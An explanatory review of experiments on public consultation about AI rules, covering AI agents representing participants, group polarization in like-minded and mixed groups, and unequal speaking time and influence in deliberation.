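*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of giving input on AI policy. The researchers, at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, recruited 746 people in the United States, using quotas to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Participants divided a budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, these were requiring companies to ask permission before using personal data, restricting government surveillance, using as little personal data as possible, and giving people control of their data and payment for its use.

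Everyone went through all three processes in random order, each time on a randomly chosen topic. In the direct discussion, the participant exchanged text messages with four AI agents playing invented members of the public. In the second, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a similar discussion. In the third, an AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy by itself, taking into account four mock interviews with invented people. An AI model wrote the final budget in all three.

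Participants changed their own preferred budgets after every process. The average change was 15.4 percentage points after the direct discussion and 13.9 after the discussion by agents. If the researchers measured this change the same way they measured distance in their simulations, a 15-point change means moving $15 of every $100 from some priorities to others.

Without a control group that simply filled in the budget twice, we can't tell how much of that movement the processes caused. The difference between the two processes, 1.5 points (p = 0.004) or about a tenth of the total change, is better evidence because the same people went through both in random order. It shows that people's answers changed more when they took part themselves, but not whether they moved towards different priorities. A company therefore can't use it to judge whether the choice of process would change the resulting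 policy. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their simple task makes changes in collective outcomes hard to detect.

The differences in satisfaction were clearer. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants gave the direct discussion an average of 7.6, representation by an agent 6.9, and the single AI 6.1. They rated both discussions fairer than the single AI, with no significant difference between the two discussions.

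Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches the questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. The same calculation gives about 58% for the end-of-study question that asked participants to compare the processes directly, and 40% for ratings given during each process. The agents fell between the other two formats on all three measures, but how close they came to direct discussion depended on the measure.

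A company also can't learn much from these ratings about how people would compare an agent with a discussion among humans, because participants never took part in such a discussion. Asked which they would prefer, participants split evenly. People who already used AI a lot or viewed it favorably were more satisfied with all three processes, which adds to the concern that those who distrust AI may not sign up.

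Using AI agents adds a new way for influence to become unequal. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues had AI agents represent AI-generated characters and randomly varied the agents' instructions. They measured influence by how closely the group's final budget matched the one each character wanted. Instructions to write longer messages, be less cooperative, or state preferences in numbers increased a character's influence. Agents that spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. Instructions to argue more analytically made no difference.

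The researchers repeated the experiment using only Google's Gemini models and reported the size of each effect. Having an agent in the group raised the average similarity between the group's budget and the one a character wanted from 68.8% to 75.0%, or 6.2 percentage points.

| Change in the agent's instructions or position | Gain in similarity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | about 3.4 |
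| Cooperativeness of 1 instead of 10 | about 3.1 |
| Stating preferences in numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |

The gain from making an agent talkative was thus more than half of a character's gain from having an agent at all. Some of that may be legitimate, since a longer message can give the model writing the budget more information about what a person wants. But a participant who knows that talkativeness helps can use it without having a better argument. People also have a reason to use it, because human participants with less cooperative agents were more inclined to prefer an agent to speaking for themselves. If everyone asked for a stubborn agent, the advantage might disappear, and the discussion could become worse for all of them.

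Anthis and colleagues first asked the simulated agents to write rules for swarms of AI agents. The agents reached agreement at the earliest possible point in all 1,000 discussions, and 916 of the resulting policies required human approval for some kinds of action. The researchers then switched to having the agents divide a budget, because a fixed sum forces people to give something up. The agents may have agreed on rules so quickly because AI models readily agree with each other, and humans might have argued for longer. Even so, a group asked to draft a specification may agree on a sentence too vague to settle whether the chatbot should give an opinion on euthanasia.

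### Rating streets alone and in groups

Discussion can also change how people interpret a question. In Montréal, 12 people in three groups rated images of 20 streets for accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. They rated the images alone, discussed them with a moderator, and then gave a collective rating. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) reports that the collective ratings differed from the individual ones and were not simply their averages. In several cases, participants had reinterpreted a criterion, noticed different details or revised an earlier rating. The exercise was part of a project that trained an AI model to score streets, so the choice between individual and group ratings could affect what such a model learns.

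Mushkani does not report how large the difference was. The study also can't show what caused it, because there was no control group, the groups had to agree on a joint score, and nobody rated the images again in private.

The reinterpretation still matters for AI rules, because they depend on words such as "balanced" and "harmful". Suppose two people strongly support the statement "a chatbot should be neutral about euthanasia". One means that it should set out the arguments on each side, and the other means that it should decline to discuss the subject. After talking, the second person may realize what the statement means to everyone else and withdraw their support. Their new answer is more useful, even though their values haven't changed.

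In a related workshop in the same project, 25 residents compared pairs of AI-generated images of public spaces, one from an original model and one from a version trained on residents' preferences. They preferred the trained model's image in 700 of 2,100 comparisons and the original's in 300, and were neutral in the other 1,100. They therefore chose the trained model in 33% of all comparisons, but in 70% of those where they expressed a preference. An organizer who left out the neutral option, or dropped neutral answers from the report, could make residents seem far more decided than they were.

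### How large the effects are

For the health trial, Carman and colleagues also published combined effects of 0.55, 0.64 and 0.33 points for the four formats on the three attitudes to evidence. These cannot be averages, because they are larger than the effect of any single format. They match the sums of the four separate effects, apart from rounding. Dividing by four gives average effects of about 0.14, 0.16 and 0.08 points. Converted to a scale from 0 to 10, this means the formats moved attitudes an average of 0.2 to 0.4 points more than reading did.

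On the same three attitudes, the largest difference between any two formats was 0.23 points, or about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants' own ratings suggested more change. When they were asked how far the event had affected their opinions, on a scale from 1 to 4, their average answers ranged from 3.0 for the online poll to 3.4 for the panel. An organizer who relied on these ratings would overestimate how far the discussion had moved the group as a whole.

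A difference of 0.6 points could still decide a close vote. Suppose that ratings of a proposed AI rule follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.45, and that everyone above the midpoint votes for the rule. If the public is evenly divided, a shift of 0.6 points turns a 50–50 split into about 59–41. If 80% of people support the rule, the same shift against it leaves 73% in favor, so the rule still passes.

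The health trial's effects may not carry over to AI rules, about which many people have weaker opinions. But judging by the size of those effects, if a company's first round of consultation finds 80% support for a rule, a second format is unlikely to reverse the result. If the first round finds 52%, the company should pay to run another format with a new sample before announcing what the public wants.

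## Mixed or like-minded groups: when discussion polarizes

Organizers can put people in mixed groups or in like-minded groups, whose members mostly agree. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) called it a "striking empirical regularity" that discussion tends to move groups, and the people in them, towards a more extreme version of what they already thought. In *On a danger of deliberative democracy*, Sunstein gives the example of a community group that meets because of a shooting at a local high school and ends up enthusiastically in favor of gun control.

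When like-minded groups polarize, ten people who mildly want a chatbot to give its opinion on euthanasia could come out of a discussion strongly wanting it, and ten who are mildly opposed could come out strongly opposed. A company that consulted only one of these groups could mistake its answer for the considered view of the public. Later experiments show that like-minded groups do not always polarize, and give some idea of what prevents it. None of these experiments was about AI.

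### Two mechanisms

In *Deliberative trouble*, Sunstein (2000) explains polarization mainly by the limited pool of arguments in a like-minded group and by people's concern for their reputation and self-image.

To see how the pool of arguments works, suppose six people discuss whether a chatbot should give its own view on euthanasia when a user asks. Between them they know ten arguments, seven in favor and three against, but each person knows only a few. To rate the proposal from 0 to 10, each person starts at 5, adds a point for every argument in favor that they know, and subtracts a point for every argument against. In the discussion, everyone shares the arguments they know, so all six end up knowing all ten.

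| Person | Arguments known in favor | Arguments known against | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

The average rose from 6.5 to 9, although nobody pressured anyone and every argument may have been sound. The sixth person began undecided and heard five new arguments in favor but only one against. If the pool had contained five arguments on each side, all six people would have finished at 5.

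The example assumes that people add up arguments. If they went by the proportion in favor instead, the average would barely move, because each person already knew a mix similar to the whole pool (69% in favor on average, compared with 70%). The mechanism works only if people grow more confident as they hear more arguments for the same side. That seems realistic, especially since people tend to look for information that confirms their beliefs and discount the rest.

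Concern for reputation can polarize a group even when nobody offers a new argument. Someone who rates the proposal 7 may think of herself as a firm supporter, then learn in the discussion that most of the others are also at about 7. To remain a firm supporter in their eyes and her own, she moves to 8. Others do the same, and the average rises. A member who started at 5 also moves towards the popular view, to fit in. Psychologists call this social comparison.

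The remedy depends on the mechanism. Organizers can correct a lopsided pool of arguments by supplying the missing ones in a briefing. They can reduce social comparison by collecting answers in private, as Deliberative Polls do, and by asking a moderator to make disagreement feel normal. A private questionnaire does not remove the influence entirely, because people may also want to live up to their self-image.

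### Two Colorado cities

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 people in Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They had no balanced briefing, discussion rules or moderators.

The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative. Views within each group also became more alike. In a working-paper version, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie add that the division between the two cities grew significantly. A company that held one meeting in each city would therefore have found the public more divided than if it had run a survey the day before.

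*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), a later article on the research, reports that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike. However, the experiment had only 63 participants in a handful of groups, all of them like-minded. It shows that unstructured talk among people who agree can polarize them, but not how much of the effect would disappear in mixed groups or with a moderator.

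### Finnish groups with rules and moderators

A larger experiment in Finland in 2012 compared like-minded and mixed groups. Researchers surveyed a random sample of adults around the city of Turku about immigration and combined each person's answers to 14 questions into a score from 0 (most opposed) to 14 (most in favor). They left out people near the middle and randomly assigned willing participants from each side to like-minded groups, mixed groups or a control group that only filled in surveys. On the day, 207 people took part in 26 groups, with four people from each side in each mixed group.

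Every group had a moderator and the same written rules about respecting other opinions, giving reasons and staying open to other points of view. Participants also heard a briefing on basic facts about immigration. After about three hours of discussion, they answered the survey questions again individually.

Opponents of immigration in mixed groups moved a long way towards the middle, from 4.33 to 6.12. Opponents in like-minded groups also moved towards the middle, from 5.05 to 5.72, although under Sunstein's law they should have become more opposed. Supporters in mixed groups did not change significantly. Supporters in like-minded groups were the only ones who polarized, and their shift was slight.

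The researchers concluded that rules, moderators and briefing can counteract polarization, but the evidence for this looks weaker when compared with the control group. Opponents in the control group also became more favorable, by 0.49 points, probably in part through regression to the mean. Subtracting that change leaves an effect of 1.30 points for opponents in mixed groups but only 0.18 for those in like-minded groups, which with 42 people is probably indistinguishable from chance. Supporters' scores fell by 0.51 points in the control group but rose in like-minded groups, so the event left like-minded supporters more than half a point closer to their own extreme than they would otherwise have been.

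The like-minded opponents therefore didn't polarize, but there is little evidence that their discussion had softened their views by the end of the day. Three weeks later their average had risen further, to 6.15, about where the opponents in mixed groups had finished. This may have been a delayed effect of the discussion, but the controls did not answer that last survey, so the rise can't be compared with any change in theirs.

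On a scale from 0 to 10, the effect on opponents in mixed groups comes to about 0.9 points. The biggest gap between formats in the US health trial was about 0.6 points, for attitudes to medical evidence. The choice between mixed and like-minded groups may therefore matter at least as much as the choice between a short meeting and a long one, although the topics are too different for an exact comparison.

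Participants learned as much in like-minded groups as in mixed ones. The average share of correct answers about immigration rose from 43% to 63%, and the gains came on questions the briefing had covered. People who learned more did not generally change their opinions more, so a rise in knowledge isn't evidence that a group has avoided polarization.

Since every group had rules and a moderator, the experiment could not show what would have happened without them. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) tested this in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* They sorted Finns by whether their attitudes to a linguistic minority were positive or negative, then put them into like-minded groups with or without deliberative norms. Some groups met in person and others online. Only the groups without these norms polarized.

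This is the best evidence that organizers can prevent polarization without changing who is in the group, because the two conditions differed only in how the discussion was run. It does not show which part of the package works, so an organizer who hands out rules without providing moderators can't count on the same result. In a related article in Swedish, Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan*, treat discussion rules and moderators as a combined remedy and note that few studies have analyzed these factors systematically.

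### Random tables in 19 American cities

In June 2010 AmericaSpeaks brought together nearly 3,000 people in 19 cities to discuss how to reduce the US budget deficit. It seated them at random, usually ten to a table, with balanced reading material and a moderator at each table. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) compared participants' opinions before and after the day on six measures, such as raising taxes on the very wealthy and slowing the growth of spending on social security.

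Random seating meant that some tables leaned to the left or right by chance. Esterling and colleagues found that people of all leanings moved towards the views of those they sat with. They found no sign that like-minded people drove each other to extremes, which would have made conservatives respond especially strongly to a table full of conservatives, and liberals to a table full of liberals. The result held up when the researchers repeated the analysis on a 2007 event about health policy in California.

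Esterling and colleagues used a narrower test of polarization than whether a group's average moves further in the direction it already leaned. If sitting at a conservative table moves everyone there to the right, including the conservatives, the table's average may still end up further right. The finding rules out a runaway effect among people who agree, but also confirms that the mix of people at a table influences what each of them thinks afterwards. A company therefore has reason to check the mix at each table as well as in the whole room.

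Among participants who found the discussion informative, liberals tended to move towards cutting programs and conservatives towards taxing the rich. Esterling and colleagues see this as a sign that people responded to reasons. One would also expect these shifts at an event organized around reducing the deficit, since both serve that goal.

### Eighty studies with a near-even split

Caluwaerts and colleagues (*Deliberation and polarization*, 2023) reviewed 80 studies from several disciplines, ranging from short classroom discussions to citizens' assemblies lasting several weekends. Of the 67 that found an effect, 29 found that discussion increased polarization and 31 found that it reduced it. The findings differ more clearly when the studies are grouped by how the discussion was designed. The counts below were calculated from percentages in the review. Caluwaerts and colleagues classified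 groups as similar or diverse by characteristics such as gender, ethnicity or party, as well as by opinion.

| Design | Studies | More polarization | Less polarization | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar members | 11 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Diverse members | 42 | 11 | 23 | 8 |
| With a moderator | 46 | 11 | 24 | 11 |
| Without a moderator | 25 | 14 | 4 | 7 |
| In person | 51 | 16 | 21 | 14 |
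| Online | 14 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The difference between discussions with and without a moderator is large, but moderators may not be responsible for all of it. Political scientists tend to use diverse groups, briefings and moderators together, and 59% of their studies found less polarization. Social psychologists more often study brief discussions without these features, and only 16% of their studies found this. Caluwaerts and colleagues add that researchers may be more likely to publish results that fit their discipline's expectations, and that moderators may unintentionally show participants what the researchers hope to see.

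The studies also define polarization differently. Of the 53 that looked at opinions on issues, 27 measured whether a group moved together towards one extreme, and 19 measured whether its members split into opposing camps. The rest of the 80 studies mostly examined how people feel about those on the other side. Discussion improved those feelings more often than it reduced differences of opinion. An organizer of discussions about AI rules mainly needs to know whether each group moved together towards an extreme, because people can end a discussion liking each other better and still propose a more extreme rule.

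### An experiment with real money

In *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025) gave each of 216 people in Germany, mostly students, ten points worth half a euro apiece. Participants first decided alone how to split the points between themselves and a local refugee organization. They then joined groups of three, chatted anonymously for up to 15 minutes and voted on how much to keep. Some groups had to agree unanimously, while in others the middle vote won. Finally, participants decided alone again.

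| Participants | Points kept: alone | In the group vote | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, like-minded group | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
| Generous, like-minded group | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |
| Selfish, mixed group | 8.81 | 6.52 | 8.45 |
| Generous, mixed group | 3.16 | 3.86 | 3.26 |

All four sets of participants moved towards an equal split when they voted in groups, although the change among generous people in like-minded groups was small enough to be due to chance. The groups had no moderator or briefing, so neither can explain why the groups did not polarize. Jachimowicz and Puppe suggest that people followed a social norm of fairness. Fairness was the most common argument in the chats, and some selfish participants hid how much they had kept in the first round.

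Most of the change disappeared when people decided alone again, so the groups had changed what people expressed much more than what they wanted. An AI company that based its rules on votes like these would get moderate rules from people whose private preferences were nearly as far apart as before.

### Why the results differ

The topic seems to matter because people feel they ought to give a particular answer to some questions. In the German experiment, selfish and generous groups both moved towards an equal split. In Finland, opponents of immigration shifted in the more socially accepted direction, even in groups where nearly everyone shared their view. The Finnish researchers thought the shift could not be fully explained by people simply giving acceptable answers, because the surveys were anonymous and the like-minded opponents kept shifting after they had gone home. In Colorado, by contrast,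 liberals and conservatives may each have had their own idea of the right answer, and moving towards it took them further apart.

If neutrality is the inoffensive answer on euthanasia, like-minded groups might move towards it too, and a lack of polarization would not show that they had thought carefully. On other AI questions, such as whether a chatbot should refuse to write political messages, liberals and conservatives might each have their own respectable answer, as they did in Colorado.

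A balanced briefing should help by adding arguments that a group lacks. Sunstein credits briefing materials for the absence of systematic polarization in James Fishkin's Deliberative Polls. *Is deliberation an antidote to extreme partisan polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one of these polls, in which more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues and their views on policy moved closer together. The voters had a diverse group as well as a briefing, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The Finnish briefing left out the most controversial matters, such as crime and unemployment, and knowing more facts did not predict a change of opinion. To counter a lopsided pool of arguments, a briefing probably has to include the other side's arguments as well as basic facts about the subject.

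Requiring a joint decision adds pressure to agree, but the German experiment suggests that groups also put this pressure on themselves. When the middle vote decided the outcome, nobody had to agree, yet 29 of 37 groups voted unanimously. Requiring unanimity made a clear difference only in selfish like-minded groups, which kept 6.8 points on average with the requirement and 7.6 without it. A company therefore needs to collect answers privately even if its voting rule permits disagreement.

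### The case for like-minded groups

Polarization is not always a fault. Lindell (2023), in *Internal dynamics at work*, describes the view that people may move away from the middle because discussion has helped them understand what they really want. A patient might have a mild opinion about how chatbots talk about dying only because they had never thought about it, and a strong one after an hour with other patients. An organizer can't tell from the distribution of opinion whether this happened or whether the patients merely encouraged each other. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, found that the people who polarized in the Finnish immigration experiment did not differ in their social, cognitive or emotional profiles from those who moderated.

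Some people also speak more freely among others like themselves. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge called for protected spaces for this in the 1990s, and other scholars have since argued that disadvantaged groups may find it easier to express their needs there than in a mixed group, where the majority may not listen. Suppose a panel of 80 people includes four who have a terminal illness. If the organizers spread them out, each will be the only patient at a table of ten and will have to explain the experience to the other nine. If the four sit together, they might discover that they all dislike it when chatbots respond to questions about dying with a crisis line number, which each of them alone might have dismissed as a personal irritation.

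Separate groups also have a disadvantage for everyone else. According to Lindell, having an immigrant in a Finnish discussion group affected the other members' opinions, and the small number of immigrants taking part was one factor behind the shifts against immigration that did occur. If the four patients meet only with each other, the other 76 people will discuss euthanasia without them.

A reasonable compromise is for the patients to meet separately and then join mixed groups, where they can present arguments they have already worked out together. None of these experiments tested that sequence. Organizers who try it could survey the patients privately before and after the separate meeting, and again after the mixed discussion, to see which views lasted.

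### Recruiting people to help write AI rules

A company can easily create a like-minded group by accident. If it invites volunteers through its own app, it will attract people who enjoy using chatbots, who may know many arguments for a more talkative model but few against. A panel of people from one profession has a similar problem. Doctors may disagree about assisted dying but still share the assumption that a chatbot should send medical questions to a doctor. Sunstein notes that groups with a strong shared identity, such as lawyers, are more likely to shift. Doctors' expertise is a good reason to consult them, but not to treat the view they reach together as the public's.

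A panel can match the population on age, gender and education and still consist of people who like AI. The Finnish experiment's organizers instead asked recruits about immigration itself before forming groups. Organizers of an AI panel would similarly ask recruits how much they trust AI companies and where they stand on the proposed rules. They would also need to check who turns up, because in Finland the strongest opponents of immigration were the most likely to stay away.

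Even with a balanced panel, random seating leaves some tables one-sided. If a fifth of participants oppose a rule, about one in nine random groups of ten will contain no opponents, and more than a third will contain at most one. With 80 participants and 16 opponents, the organizers could instead seat two opponents at each of eight tables, so that each opponent, though still outnumbered, would have an ally.

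A company that can recruit only enthusiasts or only doctors can still use what the experiments suggest about rules, moderators and briefings. It should ask critics to write their own part of the briefing, since members of a like-minded group are unlikely to raise the critics' arguments themselves. It should also publish the panel's private ratings from before the discussion alongside the final recommendation, so readers can see whether a panel that finished at 9 out of 10 started at 5 or at 8.

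## Speaking time and influence in live groups

If eight people discuss whether a chatbot should give its own view on euthanasia and two of them do half the talking, the result may mainly reflect those two people's views. But people who talk more do not always have more influence, and neither unequal talk nor unequal influence necessarily brings the result closer to what the socially advantaged members wanted.

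The people who speak most in a live group may not have the most influence. A retired lecturer might talk for twenty minutes without changing anyone's private rating, while a hospice nurse who speaks once, for forty seconds, changes five. The group's average might also move towards the view its graduates started with because the briefing happened to support that view, even though the graduates hardly spoke.

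Organizers can use transcripts or timers to see who talked. To study influence, they have to compare what people said with how others' private ratings changed afterwards. To see whether the result favored the advantaged members, they can use the domination measure, which stayed near zero in the 21 Deliberative Polls on political questions.

### Measuring unequal talk

Suppose eight people talk for 40 minutes, and their shares of the speaking time are 30%, 22%, 14%, 11%, 9%, 7%, 5% and 2%. The most talkative person speaks for 12 minutes and the quietest for 48 seconds. The top two together speak for 52% of the time, compared with 25% if everyone spoke equally.

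The top two's share is easy to explain, but it ignores how the other six divided the rest. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, takes everyone into account:

Gini = average gap between two members' shares ÷ (2 × an equal share)

Eight people form 28 pairs, and the two members of a pair differ in their share of speaking time by an average of 10.9 percentage points. The Gini coefficient is this average divided by twice the equal share of 12.5%, or 10.9 ÷ 25, which gives 0.43. It would be 0 if everyone spoke equally and 1 if one person did all the talking.

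The Gini does not show who spoke most. If the group has four men and they are the most talkative members, the average man has 19% of the speaking time and the average woman 6%. If the men's shares are instead 30%, 11%, 7% and 2%, men and women both average 12.5%. The Gini is 0.43 in both cases, so organizers also need to compare the average shares of different kinds of people.

None of these figures measures the quality of what people said. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, which describes Stanford's discussion platform, reports that a language model can estimate the quality of each contribution from a transcript, though somewhat noisily. Quality scores can also be biased. *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?* (Kim, 2025) cites a study of a European Deliberative Poll in which working-class participants justified their opinions as well as others did but scored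 lower on a standard index. This was mainly because the index counted mentions of the global economy as concern for the common good, and they did not mention it.

### Women's talk in groups of five

The best-known experiment on unequal speaking time was about redistributing income. For *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) recruited 470 students and local residents in two American communities and put them in 94 groups of five. They randomly varied the number of women in each group, from none to five, and whether the group decided by majority or unanimous vote.

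Members knew they would later earn money from a task, but not what the task was. They had to choose the most just way to redistribute their earnings, both for themselves and as a principle for society. They could let everyone keep what they earned, share everything equally, or guarantee a minimum income. Groups talked for 25 minutes on average, without a moderator, and voted by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track, so they could time everyone's speech exactly.

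The table shows the average share of speaking time in the mixed groups. An equal share is 20%.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: average man | Majority rule: average woman | Unanimity: average man | Unanimity: average woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

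In five-person groups that decided by majority rule, a lone woman spoke three-fifths as much as the average man. Women spoke as much as men only when there were four women in the group. Three women could win any vote by themselves, but each still spoke much less than either man, which the researchers had not predicted.

When groups had to decide unanimously, the gap in speaking time between men and women was small if women were outnumbered and large if they were the majority. Karpowitz and colleagues argue that a group that needs every vote has to include its minority, whether men or women. With this leverage, a lone woman spoke for close to an equal share of the time, and a lone man spoke for 29% of it.

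Each cell of the table covers only six to ten groups, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a gap in the predicted direction. The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger than the evidence for any single cell. Across all 64 mixed groups, the gap changed with the number of women differently under the two rules, and this difference was about two and a half times its standard error.

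After the discussion, members privately named the most influential person in their group. No lone woman came first under majority rule. When women were outnumbered, a woman came first in 13% of groups under majority rule and 25% under unanimity. When women were the majority, these figures were 73% and 53%. Members whose share of speaking time was ten percentage points higher received about 80% more votes. The researchers estimate that differences in speaking time account for 59% of the effect that the rule and the number of women together had on the gender gap in influence. But they did not randomly assign speaking time, and a person with good arguments may both talk more and persuade more people. The votes also measure members' reputation for influence, not whether they changed anyone's mind.

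### From speaking time to values

In *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert used the same experiment to count how often people mentioned children, families, the poor and the needy. Surveys suggest that American women give these subjects higher priority than men do.

Under majority rule, women used 6.3 such words per thousand when they were outnumbered and 15 when they were the majority. Under unanimity, they used about 11 either way. Only 13% of outnumbered women mentioned children at all under majority rule, compared with 46% under unanimity. Men also mentioned children more often under majority rule when their group had more women. The share was 19% in groups with one woman and 62% in groups with four, though only eight men were in groups with four women.

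Under majority rule, groups in which women were the majority also set a guaranteed minimum income $3,580 higher than groups in which they were outnumbered. Under unanimity, the difference was not significant. The most generous groups consisted entirely of women and set a minimum well above $30,000 under either rule.

The minimum income may have risen because women had more votes, rather than because they spoke more. Three women can outvote two men without speaking. Mendelberg and colleagues adjusted for the number of liberals in each group, which only partly rules out this explanation. In groups where women were outnumbered under majority rule, the more they talked about care relative to taxes and salaries, the less generous the decision was, which is probably not the result they wanted.

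The evidence is stronger for what people discussed than for what they decided. It is the best available evidence that conditions that reduce some people's speaking time also change which values come up. The researchers randomly assigned these conditions and found that speaking time and the values raised changed together, though they did not vary speaking time directly. A company consulting the public about AI could also miss values this way. If women are more likely to bring up the burden on relatives when discussing euthanasia, a table with one woman and a majority vote may never consider that burden.

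### Later findings, for and against

Interruptions may be part of the explanation. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found that when women were few and groups decided by majority rule, the interruptions women faced were negative on balance. These women then lost influence, in their own eyes and in other people's. The balance was positive when decisions had to be unanimous or when there were many women.

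In *Strength in Numbers*, Karpowitz, Preece and Stoddard (2020) tested part of the pattern outside the laboratory by randomly varying the number of women in accounting students' teams. Teammates again saw lone women as less influential, even after accounting for the fact that each was only one member of the team. These teams worked together for a semester, so the disadvantage is not limited to strangers who meet for half an hour.

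Moderated deliberation has often produced more equal speaking time. Showers and colleagues cite several studies of face-to-face deliberation, including Alice Siu's research on Deliberative Polls, in which women spoke as much as men or more. This is compatible with the experiment on groups of five, because Deliberative Polls have moderators and do not ask for a joint decision, so neither majority rule nor unanimity applies. No experiment has compared the two settings directly, so it isn't clear which of these features makes speaking time more equal.

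Equal speaking time does not guarantee equal influence. Kim cites research by Beauvais (2021) in which the same argument carried less authority when it seemed to come from a woman. Kim also cites jury research in which jurors of color changed their opinions more often than white jurors.

Kim's own study covered 664 young Americans who discussed electoral reform, climate policy and economic inequality on Stanford's online platform in 2021. Socially advantaged participants spoke in ways closer to traditional standards of deliberation, but less advantaged participants did not necessarily adopt their opinions. The sample allows only a limited test of the effects of education, because about three-quarters of participants had or were studying for a bachelor's degree.

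### Speaking online and face to face

Showers and colleagues counted every word spoken in the US health trial that compared four formats. The next table shows the Gini for each format and the correlations between people's characteristics and their share of the words. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and a negative one means that people with the characteristic spoke less.

| Format | Gini | Women | More education | Older | White | Black |
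|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour session | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.13 |
| Two meetings, in-person part | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Online Deliberative Poll | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.13 |
| Citizens' panel | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Participants with more education had a slightly larger share of the discussion in every format. Women spoke significantly less only in the two-hour session. White participants spoke more and Black participants less in the two-hour session and the online poll.

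All these relationships are weak. Even the strongest correlation in the table, for age in the online poll, accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how much people spoke (the square of the correlation). People spoke quite unequal amounts in all four formats, but mostly because some individuals of every kind talked a lot and others didn't. A company that only checked whether men and women spoke equally would miss most of the inequality.

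In the study by Showers and colleagues, live online voice groups divided their words about as equally as in-person citizens' panels, but the panels had about 24 members and the online groups about ten. The online groups divided their words significantly less equally than in-person groups of 12 or 13. The study's conclusion that online voice discussion was about as equal as discussion in person therefore holds for the comparison with the panels, but not for the comparison with the smaller in-person groups.

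On average, participants rated the formats with a lower Gini coefficient as more equal, but organizers cannot rely on a satisfaction survey to find out who was left out. In three of the four formats, white participants rated the discussion as less equal than Black participants did, although Black participants did not speak much more than average in any format and spoke less than average in the online poll.

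### Facilitators

A trained facilitator can ask talkative members to stop and invite quiet ones to speak. Showers and colleagues cite research by Trénel (2009) suggesting that facilitation removes the worst of the gender gap. In the health trial, the gap between white and Black participants persisted after adjusting for age and education in the online formats, but not in the in-person ones. This may be because the online groups had the least facilitation. Even with active facilitators, though, women still spoke less in the two-hour sessions.

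Unequal speaking time may come partly from how facilitators see their job. According to Karpowitz and colleagues, moderators often concentrate on airing different views, pay little attention to equal speaking time, and tend not to focus on gender at all. A company could give facilitators a running total of each person's speaking time and ask them to act on it.

A facilitator can also become the most influential person in the room. Kim cites a study of public deliberation in sub-Saharan Africa by Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in which well-educated group leaders strongly influenced less educated participants. Stanford's guidelines therefore bar in-person moderators from expressing opinions, adding outside information or taking a show of hands. An AI company's own staff would be poor facilitators for a consultation on AI rules, since participants may take their hints as instructions.

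### The speaking queue

Stanford's platform replaces the facilitator with a timed queue. Anyone who wants to speak clicks a button to join the queue, which the whole group can see. Each speaker has up to 45 seconds by default and must rejoin at the back to speak again. Other members can interrupt for 15 seconds, during which the platform pauses the speaker's clock.

The queue limits how long each turn lasts, but not how many turns a person takes. If ten people all want to speak, everyone gets a turn within seven and a half minutes, but if only two do, they can alternate for the whole session. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* reports that the developers also tried a weighted queue. It was slightly more equitable, but they chose the simple queue because it was more transparent. A company that cares more about equal speaking time could reasonably choose the weighted one.

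To draw out quiet members, the platform sends a private prompt to anyone who has not spoken for a set time, typically three minutes. Some prompts mention an argument from the briefing that the group has barely discussed. Someone who hates being called on in front of strangers may find a private message easier to answer, but also easier to ignore. A reporter for Democracy Technologies who observed a few rooms at Meta's 2023 forum on AI chatbots wrote that some participants kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated prompts. Many others did not realize they could end their turn early, so groups sat in silence until the 45 seconds ran out.

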